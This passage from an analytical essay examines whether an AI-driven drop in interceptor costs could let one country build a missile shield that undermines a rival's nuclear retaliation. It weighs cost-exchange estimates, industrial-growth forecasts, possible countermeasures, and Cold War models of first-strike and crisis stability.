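|---|---|---|
| Ground-based interceptor | $70 million | $3 million |
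| Silo for one interceptor | $21 million | little change |
| Orbiting interceptor, before launch | $0.9–1.5 million | $100,000 |
| Launch to orbit, per kg | $1,600 | $100 |

AI accounts for only part of these savings. Pimpale thinks a company like SpaceX could already build the ground-based interceptor for a quarter of its price, so AI would have to cut the remaining cost by a factor of about six. The cheaper launches would come from reusable rockets. The silo would hardly get cheaper because most of its cost is manual labor and materials, though several interceptors could share one site.

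The ground-based layer looks strong at these prices. Pimpale considers it highly likely that such interceptors could handle 20 missiles with 16 warheads each (320 in total). If each shot has a 55 percent chance of hitting, as in past tests, firing eight shots at every warhead would take 2,560 kill vehicles and give a 58 percent chance of stopping them all. With ten kill vehicles per rocket, the defense would need 256 rockets. At $24 million for each rocket and its silo, they would cost about $6 billion, not counting the extra kill vehicles.

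If the attacker hid each warhead among 19 identical decoys, the cost would rise to about $120 billion, which a superpower could still afford. The attacker could add more decoys, and the calculation leaves out radars and assumes that shots fail independently. But if Pimpale's prices are right, decoys alone might no longer make midcourse defense too expensive.

### The orbiting layer at the forecast prices

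Pimpale assumes each orbiting interceptor weighs 1,000 kg. Building 100,000 of them would cost $10 billion and launching them another $10 billion, together about 2.5 percent of one year's US defense spending.

This fleet would be less capable than its size suggests. Pimpale supposes that stopping one missile might take 10,000 interceptors in orbit, so 100,000 could stop ten fired together from one place, fewer than the sixteen a Russian submarine carries. He also assumes that a submarine fires only about one missile a minute, which would give fresh satellites time to arrive overhead.

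The $20 billion pays for only one generation of satellites, which lasts five years. The table applies his prices to his own fleet and to the fleets in the cost models, including replacements over 20 years. The satellites in the last two rows are heavier, so each costs about $280,000 including launch, rather than $200,000.

| Orbiting fleet at Pimpale's prices | Cost over 20 years | Missiles engaged at once | Cost per missile | Ratio to a $270 million ICBM |
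|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors | $80 billion | 10 | $8 billion | 30 to 1 |
| CBO's design | $6 billion | 10 | $600 million | 2 to 1 |
| Fleet against one Chinese silo field, one shot each | $14 billion | 110 | $130 million | 0.5 to 1 |
| The same, if the missiles burn out in 100 seconds | $69 billion | 110 | $630 million | 2 to 1 |

In the third row, the defender spends half as much as the attacker. So AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio, as Pimpale argues, if satellites became this cheap and China kept its slower missiles.

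Pimpale's price depends heavily on his starting estimate. CBO's satellite costs $22 million including launch, and a tenfold cut would bring that to $2.2 million, still 11 times Pimpale's figure. He starts instead from a 1988 estimate that several thousand Brilliant Pebbles would cost $1.6 billion to produce, which is close to the price that Lair, Lewis and Stein called unlikely.

### How much of the cost AI could remove

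If intellectual labor makes up a share s of an interceptor's cost and AI makes all of that labor free, only 1 − s of the cost remains, so the price falls by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The price halves if intellectual labor is 50 percent of the cost, falls fivefold if it is 80 percent, and falls tenfold if it is 90 percent.

The table applies these savings to the earlier cost-exchange ratios, using the higher price for ground-based interceptors, which includes new sites. The last column gives the share that would make the two sides' costs equal.

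| Defense | No AI savings | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 | Share needed for parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's orbiting fleet | 275 | 138 | 55 | 28 | 99.6% |
| Orbiting fleet against one Chinese silo field | 15 | 7.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 93% |
| The same, with launches at $500 per kg | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 75% |
| Ground-based, four shots at a lone warhead | 6 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 83% |
| Ground-based, 19 imperfect decoys per warhead | 16 | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 94% |
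| Ground-based, 19 identical decoys per warhead | 115 | 58 | 23 | 11.5 | 99.1% |

A tenfold cut in cost would make defense against lone warheads cheaper than offense, but not CBO's fleet or ground-based defense against good decoys.

Pimpale estimates the share from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is the direct cost of what they sell, including technicians' wages, materials, purchased parts and some engineering.

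If AI made all research and administration free and changed nothing else, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two to three. Even that estimate is generous, because research budgets also pay for propellant, hardware and test facilities. To cut costs tenfold, AI would also have to remove 70 to 80 percent of the direct costs.

Pimpale replies that the price of parts also includes intellectual labor. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and tests that qualify the device for use in space. He expects larger savings on military equipment, which requires workers with security clearances and more paperwork. These are good reasons to think intellectual labor's true share of costs is higher than the companies' accounts suggest.

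But star trackers are also expensive because companies make so few of them. Mass production would spread the cost of design and qualification over thousands of units, with or without AI. By the 30,000th satellite, design is a small part of the price, and most of the rest is materials, machinery and physical work. The cost-exchange ratio depends on the price of the next interceptor, and design probably makes up a smaller share of that price than of spending at two companies that are still investing heavily in new rockets.

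The table also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If AI cut the leader's costs by 90 percent (tenfold) and the rival's by 80 percent (fivefold), the ratio would improve only by a factor of two.

### Factories, launches and tests

The same formula limits how much time AI can save. If design and analysis took up 80 percent of a ten-year program, doing them instantly would still leave two years of building and testing. Pimpale accepts this limit, known in computing as Amdahl's law, and says that even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments.

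He allows three to five years to build the shield. To finish 100,000 satellites in that time, factories would have to complete 55 to 90 every day. The satellites would weigh 100,000 tonnes and take 1,000 launches of 100 tonnes each to put in orbit. Maintaining the fleet would then take another 20,000 satellites and 200 launches a year. Pimpale says that 10,000 interceptors would roughly match the number of Starlink internet satellites now in orbit.

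Manufacturers would also have to learn to make the interceptors reliably. Pimpale calls this the largest technical uncertainty in his forecast, because it depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which workers learn by doing and rarely write down. AI might help manufacturers find faults sooner, but they would still have to fire the interceptors' rocket motors on a test stand.

Testing the whole defense could take longer still. Confidence that it stops 99 percent of warheads would require about 300 tests without a failure, which would take almost six years at one test a week. The leading country could accept less certainty or rely on simulations, but it would risk losing cities if the defense then failed in a real attack.

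### If robots could build the factories

Pimpale's forecast doesn't depend on better robots. If AI could also do physical work, the labor share would limit savings less. Much of the price of steel, fuel and machine tools goes to paying miners, builders and factory workers, so robots could reduce the costs that remain after AI automates office work.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, tries to estimate how quickly this could happen. He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Such a system could also control robots. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

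Factories could then make their own workforce, and output could grow as fast as machines could build more machines. Binder calculates that speed from US government tables showing what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The detailed version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, assumes 2017 production methods and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year.

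Construction delays and costlier raw materials change the doubling time only modestly, to between nine months and a year and a half. If people consume part of the output instead of reinvesting it, doubling takes roughly one to three years. *The AI industrial explosion part 3: going faster* also allows production methods to change, and estimates that doubling could take as little as four to eight months.

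The early years would be much slower, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years. He also expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and construction in the short run. A government that began its shield during this boom might therefore pay more for factories.

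Some gains might come before the robots. *The industrial explosion*, an earlier essay, argues that AI could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. That figure comes from multiplying three rough guesses: workers might become twice as productive, companies might be three times better run, and the number of manual workers might double as people left office jobs. The essay says these figures are uncertain, and no industry has yet shown gains of this size from AI management.

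Binder's work is good evidence that materials and factory equipment would not rule out very fast growth. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will become able to do nearly all physical work, or when. A forum user who reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), made the same criticism. Binder writes that AGI could arrive in 2030 or 2050.

Suppose he is right, and two rivals of equal size automate at different times. Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times its rival's production. If both sides spent the same share of their output on the contest, the leader would need a head start of about 2.6 years to overcome a cost-exchange ratio of 6 to 1. A ratio of 15 to 1 would take 3.9 years, and CBO's 275 to 1 would take 8.1. If output doubled every six months, these leads would be half as long.

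The leader might not need to reach parity, though. The $2.5 trillion ground-based defense against Russia's deployed missiles would cost $125 billion a year if spread over 20 years. An economy that had grown tenfold could easily pay that and buy more interceptors to reduce leakage. The main limits on the defense would then be sensors that could not distinguish warheads from decoys, failures that affect many interceptors at once, and whatever Russia did in the meantime.

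### Progress by late 2026

Pimpale reported in 2026 that AI could complete software tasks that take a person an hour, with 80 percent reliability. He expected it to handle tasks that take several days in the early 2030s. By December 2026, leading systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI had also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI's software abilities are improving faster than he forecast, so automated design may arrive before the mid-2030s.

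A computer can check a program or a proof in minutes, and the AI can then try again. Physical hardware, such as a rocket motor or an infrared sensor, takes longer to build and test, and a failed attempt costs more. Pimpale acknowledges that AI still makes frequent mistakes in physical reasoning, but he attributes them to a lack of training data, which he says companies could fix. His shorter paper, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, cites demonstrations of 3D modeling and Anthropic's work on electrical engineering. Binder mentions robots that can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

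These are signs of progress, but no public evidence yet shows that AI has made a rocket or satellite ten times cheaper. Forecasts that AI will soon design interceptors are therefore more credible than forecasts that it will soon make 100,000 of them at a price no one has achieved.

### Why others expect retaliation to survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to improve missile defense without removing the attacker's advantage. Winter-Levy says on 80,000 Hours that large defenses take years to develop and that rivals will respond in the meantime. They can use decoys, fire large salvos, hide the data that the defender's AI needs, and attack from unexpected directions or with hypersonic weapons. Many of these responses would not require AI as good as the leader's.

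A perfect missile defense would still leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy mentions underwater drones, such as Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon, released near ports, and small devices smuggled into the defended country in advance. He compares the smuggling to Ukraine's operation against Russian airfields, in which agents hid drones deep inside Russia.

Pimpale answers some of this. Hypersonic gliders are heavy, so a Russian Sarmat missile that could carry 16 ordinary warheads can carry only three gliders. Poseidon can strike only the coast, where sonar could detect it and torpedoes could destroy it. He also thinks a successful first strike would have eliminated most of the submarines that could launch Poseidon. These answers are persuasive if the rival is planning a large attack, but less so if it wants only to keep a believable chance of destroying two or three coastal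 cities.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure that deterrence would survive, but they warn against assuming that AI could do anything. Nuclear weapons rely on simple, decades-old technology, much of which cannot be hacked over a network. If governments came to fear an AI-equipped rival, Goldstein and Salib expect them to protect their arsenals in dangerous ways. Governments might let more officers order a launch, or they might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps sending a coded signal to stop them.

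In their most extreme example, a weaker state could hide a large stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, hoping that the resulting climate damage would ruin its attacker too. Missile defense would be irrelevant because the weapons would never be launched.

Pimpale examines a related threat, bombs built to spread as much fallout as possible from the weaker state's own territory. He thinks they might kill tens of thousands to millions of people in the leading country, depending on how well it prepared. They could work as a deterrent, but they would do far more harm to the people of the country that built them, and the leading country might doubt that any government would carry out the threat. The weapons would also sit at fixed sites, where a first strike might destroy them.

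Other researchers doubt that even superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could disarm a nuclear power. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that attempts to disable a rival's weapons before launch could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. That is close to the size of attack Pimpale wants his shield to stop, so the two forecasts can both be right about the first strike and still disagree about the retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such a shield, even one designed by superintelligence.

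Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for a fast takeoff lasting only weeks or months. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy says a rival's deterrent could be vulnerable for a time if AI progress becomes a military advantage faster than the rival can adapt. He still expects physics, testing and bureaucracy to slow the leader down. RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued that some of the problems may be impossible to compute even for very advanced AI, but Winter-Levy says he might not go that far.

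### Whether a rival would have time to respond

Both sides agree that other countries would notice the shield being built. Winter-Levy says that missile defense changes the physical world, while software that finds mobile launchers in existing satellite images could improve greatly without anyone outside noticing. Pimpale likewise says that a government could not disguise large interceptor fields or a fleet of boost-phase weapons, and he thinks the shield suits an open build-up better than a secret one.

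They disagree about what a rival could do with the warning. Pimpale expects the leader to use its better AI to answer each countermeasure faster than the rival can invent the next. This is plausible when a software update is enough, because the leader could send it to every interceptor in hours. But if the leader had to redesign its satellites, replacing the whole fleet at the normal rate would take five years, while a rival might need to modify only a few hundred missiles.

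*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about a country that falls behind. It notes that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, and warns that a state working at this pace might be unable to keep up with an adversary that had used AI to speed up its science. But some of a rival's responses would not require a new submarine or warhead.

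| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Russia loads stored warheads onto bombers | hours or days |
| Russia adds warheads to its submarines | months |
| Russia adds warheads to its ICBMs | several years |
| The US replaces the THAAD and Patriot interceptors it fired in 2026 | three years or more |
| The leader builds Pimpale's shield, with AI | three to five years |
| US electricity generation doubles after AGI, in Binder's forecast | about four years |
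| The US modifies a warhead | about ten years |
| The US builds its first Columbia-class missile submarine | 11 years (2020 to 2031) |

Russia could therefore put many more warheads on its submarines before such a shield was ready. Those warheads would help only if enough of the submarines survived. Pimpale expects each further addition to become less worthwhile for the country that is behind as its rival's cost advantage grows, though loading stored warheads is cheap.

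The leader would also have to stay ahead throughout construction. Pimpale put the American lead over China at about seven months in 2026. If output doubled every year, that lead would give the United States only about 1.5 times China's production. He expects the lead to grow as governments make AI research more secret and better AI speeds up work on its successors. Rendall and colleagues note that others think spying could quickly erase any advantage.

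Russia, by contrast, would not gain an AI industry by waiting. Pimpale assumes Russia would rely on openly available models several years behind the best, but in late 2026 the strongest open models were only months behind.

A much faster build-up would favor the leader. If robots could build a shield in months, a rival might have time to load some warheads but not to build new missiles or develop better decoys. Even in Binder's forecast, the first AGI would not make that speed possible, because the factories and power plants would take years to build. It would become more plausible after an automated economy had doubled several times, if the rival still had nothing comparable.

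## Strategic models: what an effective shield would do to the incentives for war

In Pimpale's forecast, the leading country attacks its rival's nuclear weapons first, so its shield has to stop only the weapons that survive. This is far easier than stopping an intact arsenal, so even a mediocre shield can alarm a nuclear power. Strategists have argued for decades about whether such a shield would make war more or less likely.

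### How a first strike changes the arithmetic

Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival carries out a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy nuclear weapons before they can be launched. A fraction s of the warheads survives and is launched in retaliation, and the rival's defense stops each one with probability p. On average, 1,000 × s × (1 − p) warheads arrive. If 5 percent survive and the defense stops 90 percent of those, five of the 50 surviving warheads arrive. Without the first strike, the same defense would let 100 through.

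| Warheads that survive | 50% stopped | 90% stopped | 99% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (no first strike) | 500 arrive | 100 | 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| 50 | 25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |

Halving the number of warheads that survive the attacker's first strike reduces retaliation as much as halving the share that gets through its defense, and errors in the two estimates multiply. If the attacker expects 50 warheads to survive and its defense to stop 90 percent of them, it expects five to arrive. If 100 survive and the defense stops only 80 percent, 20 arrive.

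Five is also only the average number of warheads that would get through. If each interception is independent, a 90 percent defense has about a 0.5 percent chance of stopping all 50. For even odds of stopping them all, it would need a 98.6 percent chance of stopping each one, compared with 99.93 percent against the full 1,000. The allowable failure rate is about 20 times higher after a first strike, but still very low.

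Warheads can also survive in batches. Suppose the strike has an even chance of destroying everything or missing one submarine with 100 warheads. The average number of surviving warheads is still 50, but the attacker would face either no retaliation or about ten nuclear explosions.

The number of interceptors matters too. Against 50 surviving warheads, America's 44 ground-based interceptors could target at most 44, with one shot at each. If each shot had a 55 percent chance of hitting and there were no decoys, about 26 warheads would get through.

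Planners made similar calculations in the 1960s from the retaliating country's point of view. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Myth of Overkill* supposed that a Soviet attack struck 90 percent of American forces, that 30 percent of the rest worked, and that Soviet defenses stopped 70 percent of those. About 1 percent of the original force would get through. The article used this result to dispute the claim that the United States had far more weapons than it needed. A country facing a shield today could use the same reasoning to justify a larger arsenal.

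### Could a first strike leave so few?

In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) used a simple model of a nuclear exchange to argue that the United States might soon be able to disarm both Russia and China. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can devastate the other even after absorbing an attack. In a companion essay in *Foreign Affairs*, they argued that the missile defenses the United States could plausibly build would be useful mainly after an American first strike, when even a modest shield might cope with the few enemy missiles left.

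Critics disputed some of the facts behind the model. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) questioned the claims that Russian bomber crews rarely trained and that Russia stored the bombers' warheads away from the bomber bases. It added that these details hardly mattered, because Russian planners had never expected bombers to survive a surprise attack. That second point does little to show that Russia could retaliate, since it leaves submarines and mobile missiles to provide nearly all of the retaliation.

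The 2006 result also reflects the arsenals of its time. Lieber and Press described China's nuclear modernization as glacial, but China now has about 475 ICBM launchers. Their later work relies less on arsenal size. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argue that more accurate weapons have made hardened silos less safe, and that better remote sensing has made mobile forces harder to hide.

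In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were vulnerable. Their argument doesn't show that Russian or Chinese submarines are safe, because those operate in different waters and face different navies. A single Russian submarine carries about twice the 50 warheads in the example above, so the result could depend almost entirely on whether the submarines survive.

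### The fear of going second

Two countries can end up in a war that neither wants. Schelling (1980, first published 1960) gives the example of an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, and each has a growing reason to fire first. Schelling wrote that the danger between nuclear powers is likewise each side's fear that it will fare much worse if it doesn't strike first.

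Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who later worked at the RAND Corporation, tried to measure the part of it that depends only on weapons, which *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) calls first-strike stability. The paper leaves out stress, bad information and misjudged intentions, which Kent did not think anyone could quantify.

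RAND's *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), Kent's memoir, explains the method he developed with David Thaler. The cost of a nuclear war to one side is

C = D(self) + λ × [1 − D(rival)]

where each D is the fraction of a country's people, industry and other valued assets that the war destroys. The second term counts damage the country failed to inflict. Kent gave it a weight, λ, of 0.3, because leaders would care more about their own losses. If each side lost 70 percent, the cost to each would be 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

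If C₁ is the cost of going first and C₂ the cost of going second, then for sides A and B

stability index = (C₁ ÷ C₂ for A) × (C₁ ÷ C₂ for B)

An index of 1 means neither side can reduce its losses by striking first. The closer the index is to 0, the more there is to gain by striking first. The damage figures in this table are hypothetical, and the two sides are identical in the first three rows.

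| Situation | Damage suffered if first / second | Cost of going first | Cost of going second | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defenses | 90% / 95% | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Partial defenses on both sides | 20% / 70% | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Nearly perfect defenses on both sides | 1% / 2% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Nearly perfect defense on one side only | owner 0% / 0%; rival 90% / 90% | owner 0.03; rival 1.20 | owner 0.03; rival 1.20 | 1.00 |

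Partial defenses produce the worst result because they can stop a weakened retaliation but not a full first strike. Kent and Thaler found the same pattern when they put estimates of the real American and Soviet forces of about 1989 into the model. Stability was fairly robust with no defenses and with very strong ones, and lowest when the American defense could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet defense about 2,000 to 5,000. When Kent showed a chart of these results to a senior SDI official, the official said, "This is where we want to be," and pointed near the middle, where stability was lowest.

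The last row of the table shows a weakness in the index. The shield's owner could destroy its rival without suffering any damage, yet the index is a perfect 1.00 because the owner does equally well whether it strikes first or second. The index measures only the pressure to strike before the other side does, so it leaves out the risk that a country might start a war because it expects to win.

Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, included that second motive. In his model, peace also has a cost to an aggressive country, which counts its failure to damage its rival as a loss. In one example with equal forces and no defenses, peace costs 0.38, going first costs 0.33 and going second costs 0.74. Neither side knows which of them would manage to strike first. If u is a country's chance of being first, it prefers war only if

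0.33u + 0.74(1 − u) < 0.38

which requires u to be above about 88 percent. Doubt about who would strike first therefore restrains both sides. Suppose one side now built a shield that reduced its cost of going second to 0.45 and changed nothing else. It would then prefer war if it had more than about a 58 percent chance of going first. In Kent's index, the same change would count as an improvement, because it narrows the gap between going first and going second. Much of the disagreement about shields comes down to which of these motives is the more dangerous.

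### Why building the shield may be the dangerous part

Kent and his colleague Randall DeValk distinguished two ways a country could survive a nuclear war. It has "assured survival" if its defense can stop every warhead its rival owns, and "conditional survival" if it can stop only the warheads the rival would have left after the country struck first.

Kent's memoir describes a case in which each superpower can stop 3,800 warheads. The Soviet Union has 7,000 warheads and the United States has 5,000, of which 3,000 are safely at sea. If the Soviets fire 5,000 at American silos, 1,200 get through, leaving the United States with 800 warheads on land and 3,000 at sea, all of which the Soviet defense can stop. If the United States strikes first, its attack on Soviet silos fails completely, and 3,200 Soviet warheads then reach their targets. With equal defenses, only the Soviet Union can survive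 a war by striking first.

In the 1,000-warhead example, this condition could last nine and a half years. If only 50 warheads would survive a first strike, the shield's owner enters the conditional zone when it can stop 50 and leaves it when it can stop 1,000. If the shield's capacity grew by 100 warheads a year, its owner would enter the zone after six months and leave it after ten years. During that time, the rival could still do enormous damage by firing everything first, but not by waiting to retaliate. Once the shield could stop all 1,000, the rival would gain nothing from firing first either.

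The rival can shorten this period by protecting its forces. If 800 of its warheads would survive, the dangerous zone lasts only two years.

A rival that expects to lose its ability to retaliate might therefore act early. In the table below, country A is building a shield and country B must decide what to do before the shield is finished. The hypothetical figures are B's losses on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is national destruction.

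| B's choice | A never attacks | A attacks when the shield is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Attack the unfinished shield | 20 | 20 |
| Launch a nuclear first strike now | 80 | 80 |

If q is the chance that A will eventually attack, B's expected loss from waiting is 100q. Attacking the shield, for example by shooting at satellites, is better than waiting once q is above 20 percent. A nuclear strike is better than waiting only if q is above 80 percent, and B would have no reason to choose it if attacking the shield would work. The greater danger in this example is a limited attack that starts a larger war. If A expected B to act, A might attack before the shield was ready, which is Schelling's problem.

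Waiting could also hurt B even if A never fired a weapon. If A used its finished shield to extract concessions worth 20 points, attacking the unfinished shield would be at least as good for B as waiting, whatever B believed about A's intentions.

*First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) concluded that nationwide defenses would generally erode stability if either superpower built them in competition with the other's missiles. It added that a small defense against accidental launches and third countries might avoid this, but that the first phase of SDI appeared too large. *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Glaser and Fetter, 2001) made a related distinction, describing the decision whether to build a defense only against small missile forces in "rogue states" as a "normal" security question about feasibility, risk and cost.

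Other models gave different answers. *Interaction of strategic defenses with crisis stability*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, found that combining boost-phase and midcourse defenses would increase stability. It also found that a one-sided defense would reduce the number of weapons delivered without changing the index. That second result resembles the last row of the index table, and it is reassuring only if the shield's owner does not want to start a war. The conflicting results show that defenses are not always destabilizing, and that their effect depends on which weapons would survive and which the defense could stop.

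The Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense*, which supported SDI, proposed reducing the danger by starting with partial defenses. It considered protecting offensive forces as important in the near term as protecting the population. Short-range interceptors around silos would let more missiles survive a first strike without doing much to protect distant cities. If both sides defended their silos first, the conditional zone would shrink. The plan would not work as well with interceptors in orbit, because a rival could not tell which targets they were meant to protect.

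### Mutual and one-sided defense dominance

Once missile defense is effective, the result could be mutual defense dominance, in which neither side can do the other much harm with nuclear missiles, or one-sided dominance, in which only one country is protected and it can still destroy the other. Reagan hoped for mutual dominance and offered to share SDI's technology with the Soviet Union. A shield made possible by an AI lead would probably produce one-sided dominance, at least at first.

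Charles Glaser, a political scientist, questioned even mutual defenses in his 1984 article *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad*. Defenses reduce the damage if war happens, but they can also make war more likely. A defense that cut the damage from a nuclear war by 80 percent, for example, would still increase the expected damage if it made war more than five times as likely.

Glaser gave several reasons why effective defenses might make war more likely. Fear of nuclear weapons makes the great powers cautious about fighting each other at all, and without it they might be more willing to start a conventional war. A world of nearly perfect defenses would also be fragile. If both defenses could stop everything, the first country to find a way to land 50 warheads would gain an enormous advantage, whereas 50 more change little when both sides can already land 1,000. Each side would have strong reasons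 to look for such a breakthrough and to fear that its rival had found one.

Keith Payne (2021) describes a Cold War "stability paradigm" under which American officials openly called their own country's vulnerability stabilizing, because it gave Soviet leaders confidence in their deterrent. Payne and Colin Gray, who were among the best-known critics of this view, doubted that a country should leave its survival to an adversary's restraint. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Gray was convinced that thinking through what to do if deterrence failed was prudent and could also help prevent war.

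In *Nuclear policy and the defensive transition* (Foreign Affairs, 1984), Payne and Gray argued that nuclear disarmament was politically feasible only if combined with a greater emphasis on defense. Defenses make cheating less rewarding. If two countries without defenses gave up all their nuclear weapons and one secretly kept 20, it could dominate the other. If each had a defense that could stop 50, the hidden 20 would be worth much less. A Los Alamos paper by Canavan similarly argued that defenses would allow deep cuts without loss of stability.

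This is the strongest case for defense dominance, but it depends on cooperation. Payne and Gray expected political rivalry to continue, and wanted both offensive and defensive weapons to remain effective during the transition. Two rivals would have to reduce their missiles and expand their defenses at compatible rates while each worried that the other was ahead. In Kent and DeValk's model, the United States would need to build its defenses almost twice as fast as the Soviet Union to stay out of the most dangerous zone, which would be difficult to write into a treaty.

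None of this helps when only one country has a shield. The undefended country has no reason to disarm, since a smaller arsenal would be easier to stop. It would have to trust its rival not to attack or make demands, and it could do little to punish either.

### Defending one's own second strike

Supporters of Golden Dome often reply that the US deterrent is the one in danger. Peters (2026) argues in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* that mutual vulnerability cannot work among three nuclear powers, because two of them together might be able to disarm the third even if neither could alone. He concludes that a secure American second strike will probably require homeland defenses.

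A simple example supports part of this. Suppose three countries have 1,000 warheads each, and it takes two attacking warheads to destroy one on the ground. One attacker can destroy 500 of its victim's warheads, and two attackers together can destroy all 1,000. If the victim has a defense that stops half of the incoming warheads, it takes four attacking warheads to destroy one of the victim's, so the two attackers together can destroy only 500.

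But the calculation assumes the attackers know where all the victim's warheads are. If 400 of them are on submarines nobody can find, they survive an attack by two countries as easily as an attack by one. Snyder and Pelopidas's objection to Lieber and Press therefore weakens Peters's case too. The United States already has a secure second strike if its submarines are safe. If they are not, interceptors around silos and bomber bases could make up for some of the loss without the national shield that Trump ordered.

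Peters also says there is no evidence that a well-defended country would be more likely to attack. For the first 15 years of the Cold War, the United States had a large nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union and did not attack. This is evidence against models in which leaders attack whenever they calculate that attacking is better. But it is one country's record over a short period, and Lieber and Press note that the highest level of the US government had approved plans for a preemptive strike. A Russian or Chinese leader who knew about those plans might find the US record less reassuring than Peters does.

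Near the end, he concedes that a country with both a secure second strike and the ability to disarm a rival might look highly threatening, and that weapons alone might not keep three powers stable. His paper is therefore a stronger argument for protecting American forces than for building a shield that could cancel everyone else's retaliation.

The Heritage Foundation, which published Peters's paper, tested defenses in exercises with seven nuclear-armed players between November 2004 and January 2005. Its report, *Nuclear Games*, found that defenses did not add to instability and may have contributed to stability. The exercises included more countries than the Cold War models did, but the players had nothing real at stake, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a president would do with missiles on the way.

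### Coercion with a partial shield

Most nuclear threats do not end in war. The outcome of a nuclear crisis can depend on which side will take the greater risk, as Winter-Levy said. This contest is called brinkmanship. In 2003, the political scientist Robert Powell used a formal model of it to study how missile defense would affect the United States in confrontations with smaller nuclear states.

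In a simplified version, winning a dispute is worth V to the defended country, backing down is worth 0, and a nuclear attack that gets through causes a loss of D. If standing firm creates a chance r of an attack, the country will stand firm as long as (1 − r)V is greater than rD, or r < V ÷ (V + D). A defense that stops the attack with probability p reduces the expected loss from an attack from D to D(1 − p). The table uses V = 10 and D = 100.

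| Chance of stopping the attack | Highest risk of attack worth taking | Resulting chance that an attack gets through |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 17% | 8% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.9% |

A 50 percent defense makes the United States almost twice as willing to risk an attack, but hardly changes its chance of suffering one. The United States would mainly gain bargaining power. With a 90 percent defense, it might accept an even chance that its rival will fire. An attack would also be a disaster for the rival, because the United States would retaliate.

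These are the highest risks the country would accept, and a real crisis would usually end well before reaching them. A rival that sees it has less leverage may back down sooner. But it may also misjudge how far the United States would go, and Powell's model includes this uncertainty about resolve. A country with a shield could therefore win more disputes while also facing a higher chance that a dispute ends in the worst outcome.

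The benefit would be smaller against a great power. A partial shield that stopped a few warning shots would leave Russia able to fire hundreds of warheads, so the consequences of pushing Russia too far would hardly change. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) concluded that the United States should not try to preserve an ability to limit the damage from a Chinese nuclear attack. They argued that this ability would add little to deterrence and would increase the pressure to escalate in a crisis.

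### Decisions about a shield nobody has tested

All these models assume that both sides know how good the shield is. In practice, as Parnas argued about SDI, a shield's owner could not test it against a full attack. Suppose a shield has a 90 percent chance of stopping all 50 surviving warheads and a 10 percent chance of failing completely. That risk of 50 nuclear explosions should deter almost any leader who has the option of peace.

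A rival that gives the shield only a 30 percent chance of working may still be unwilling to accept that chance of having lost its deterrent. So over a wide range of probabilities, a shield can be too unreliable for its owner to use but still worrying enough for a rival to act against it. The rival could worry a little less if it understood the owner's doubts, but it cannot read the classified test results, and the owner has reason to sound confident to deter attacks. When Hegseth says that an autonomous weapon worked "flawlessly", Russian and Chinese planners cannot safely assume he is exaggerating.

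Neither the shield's owner nor its rival can predict the result of a battle, because the owner keeps its sensors and software secret and the rival does the same with its decoys. A sudden improvement in AI could also make old estimates useless.

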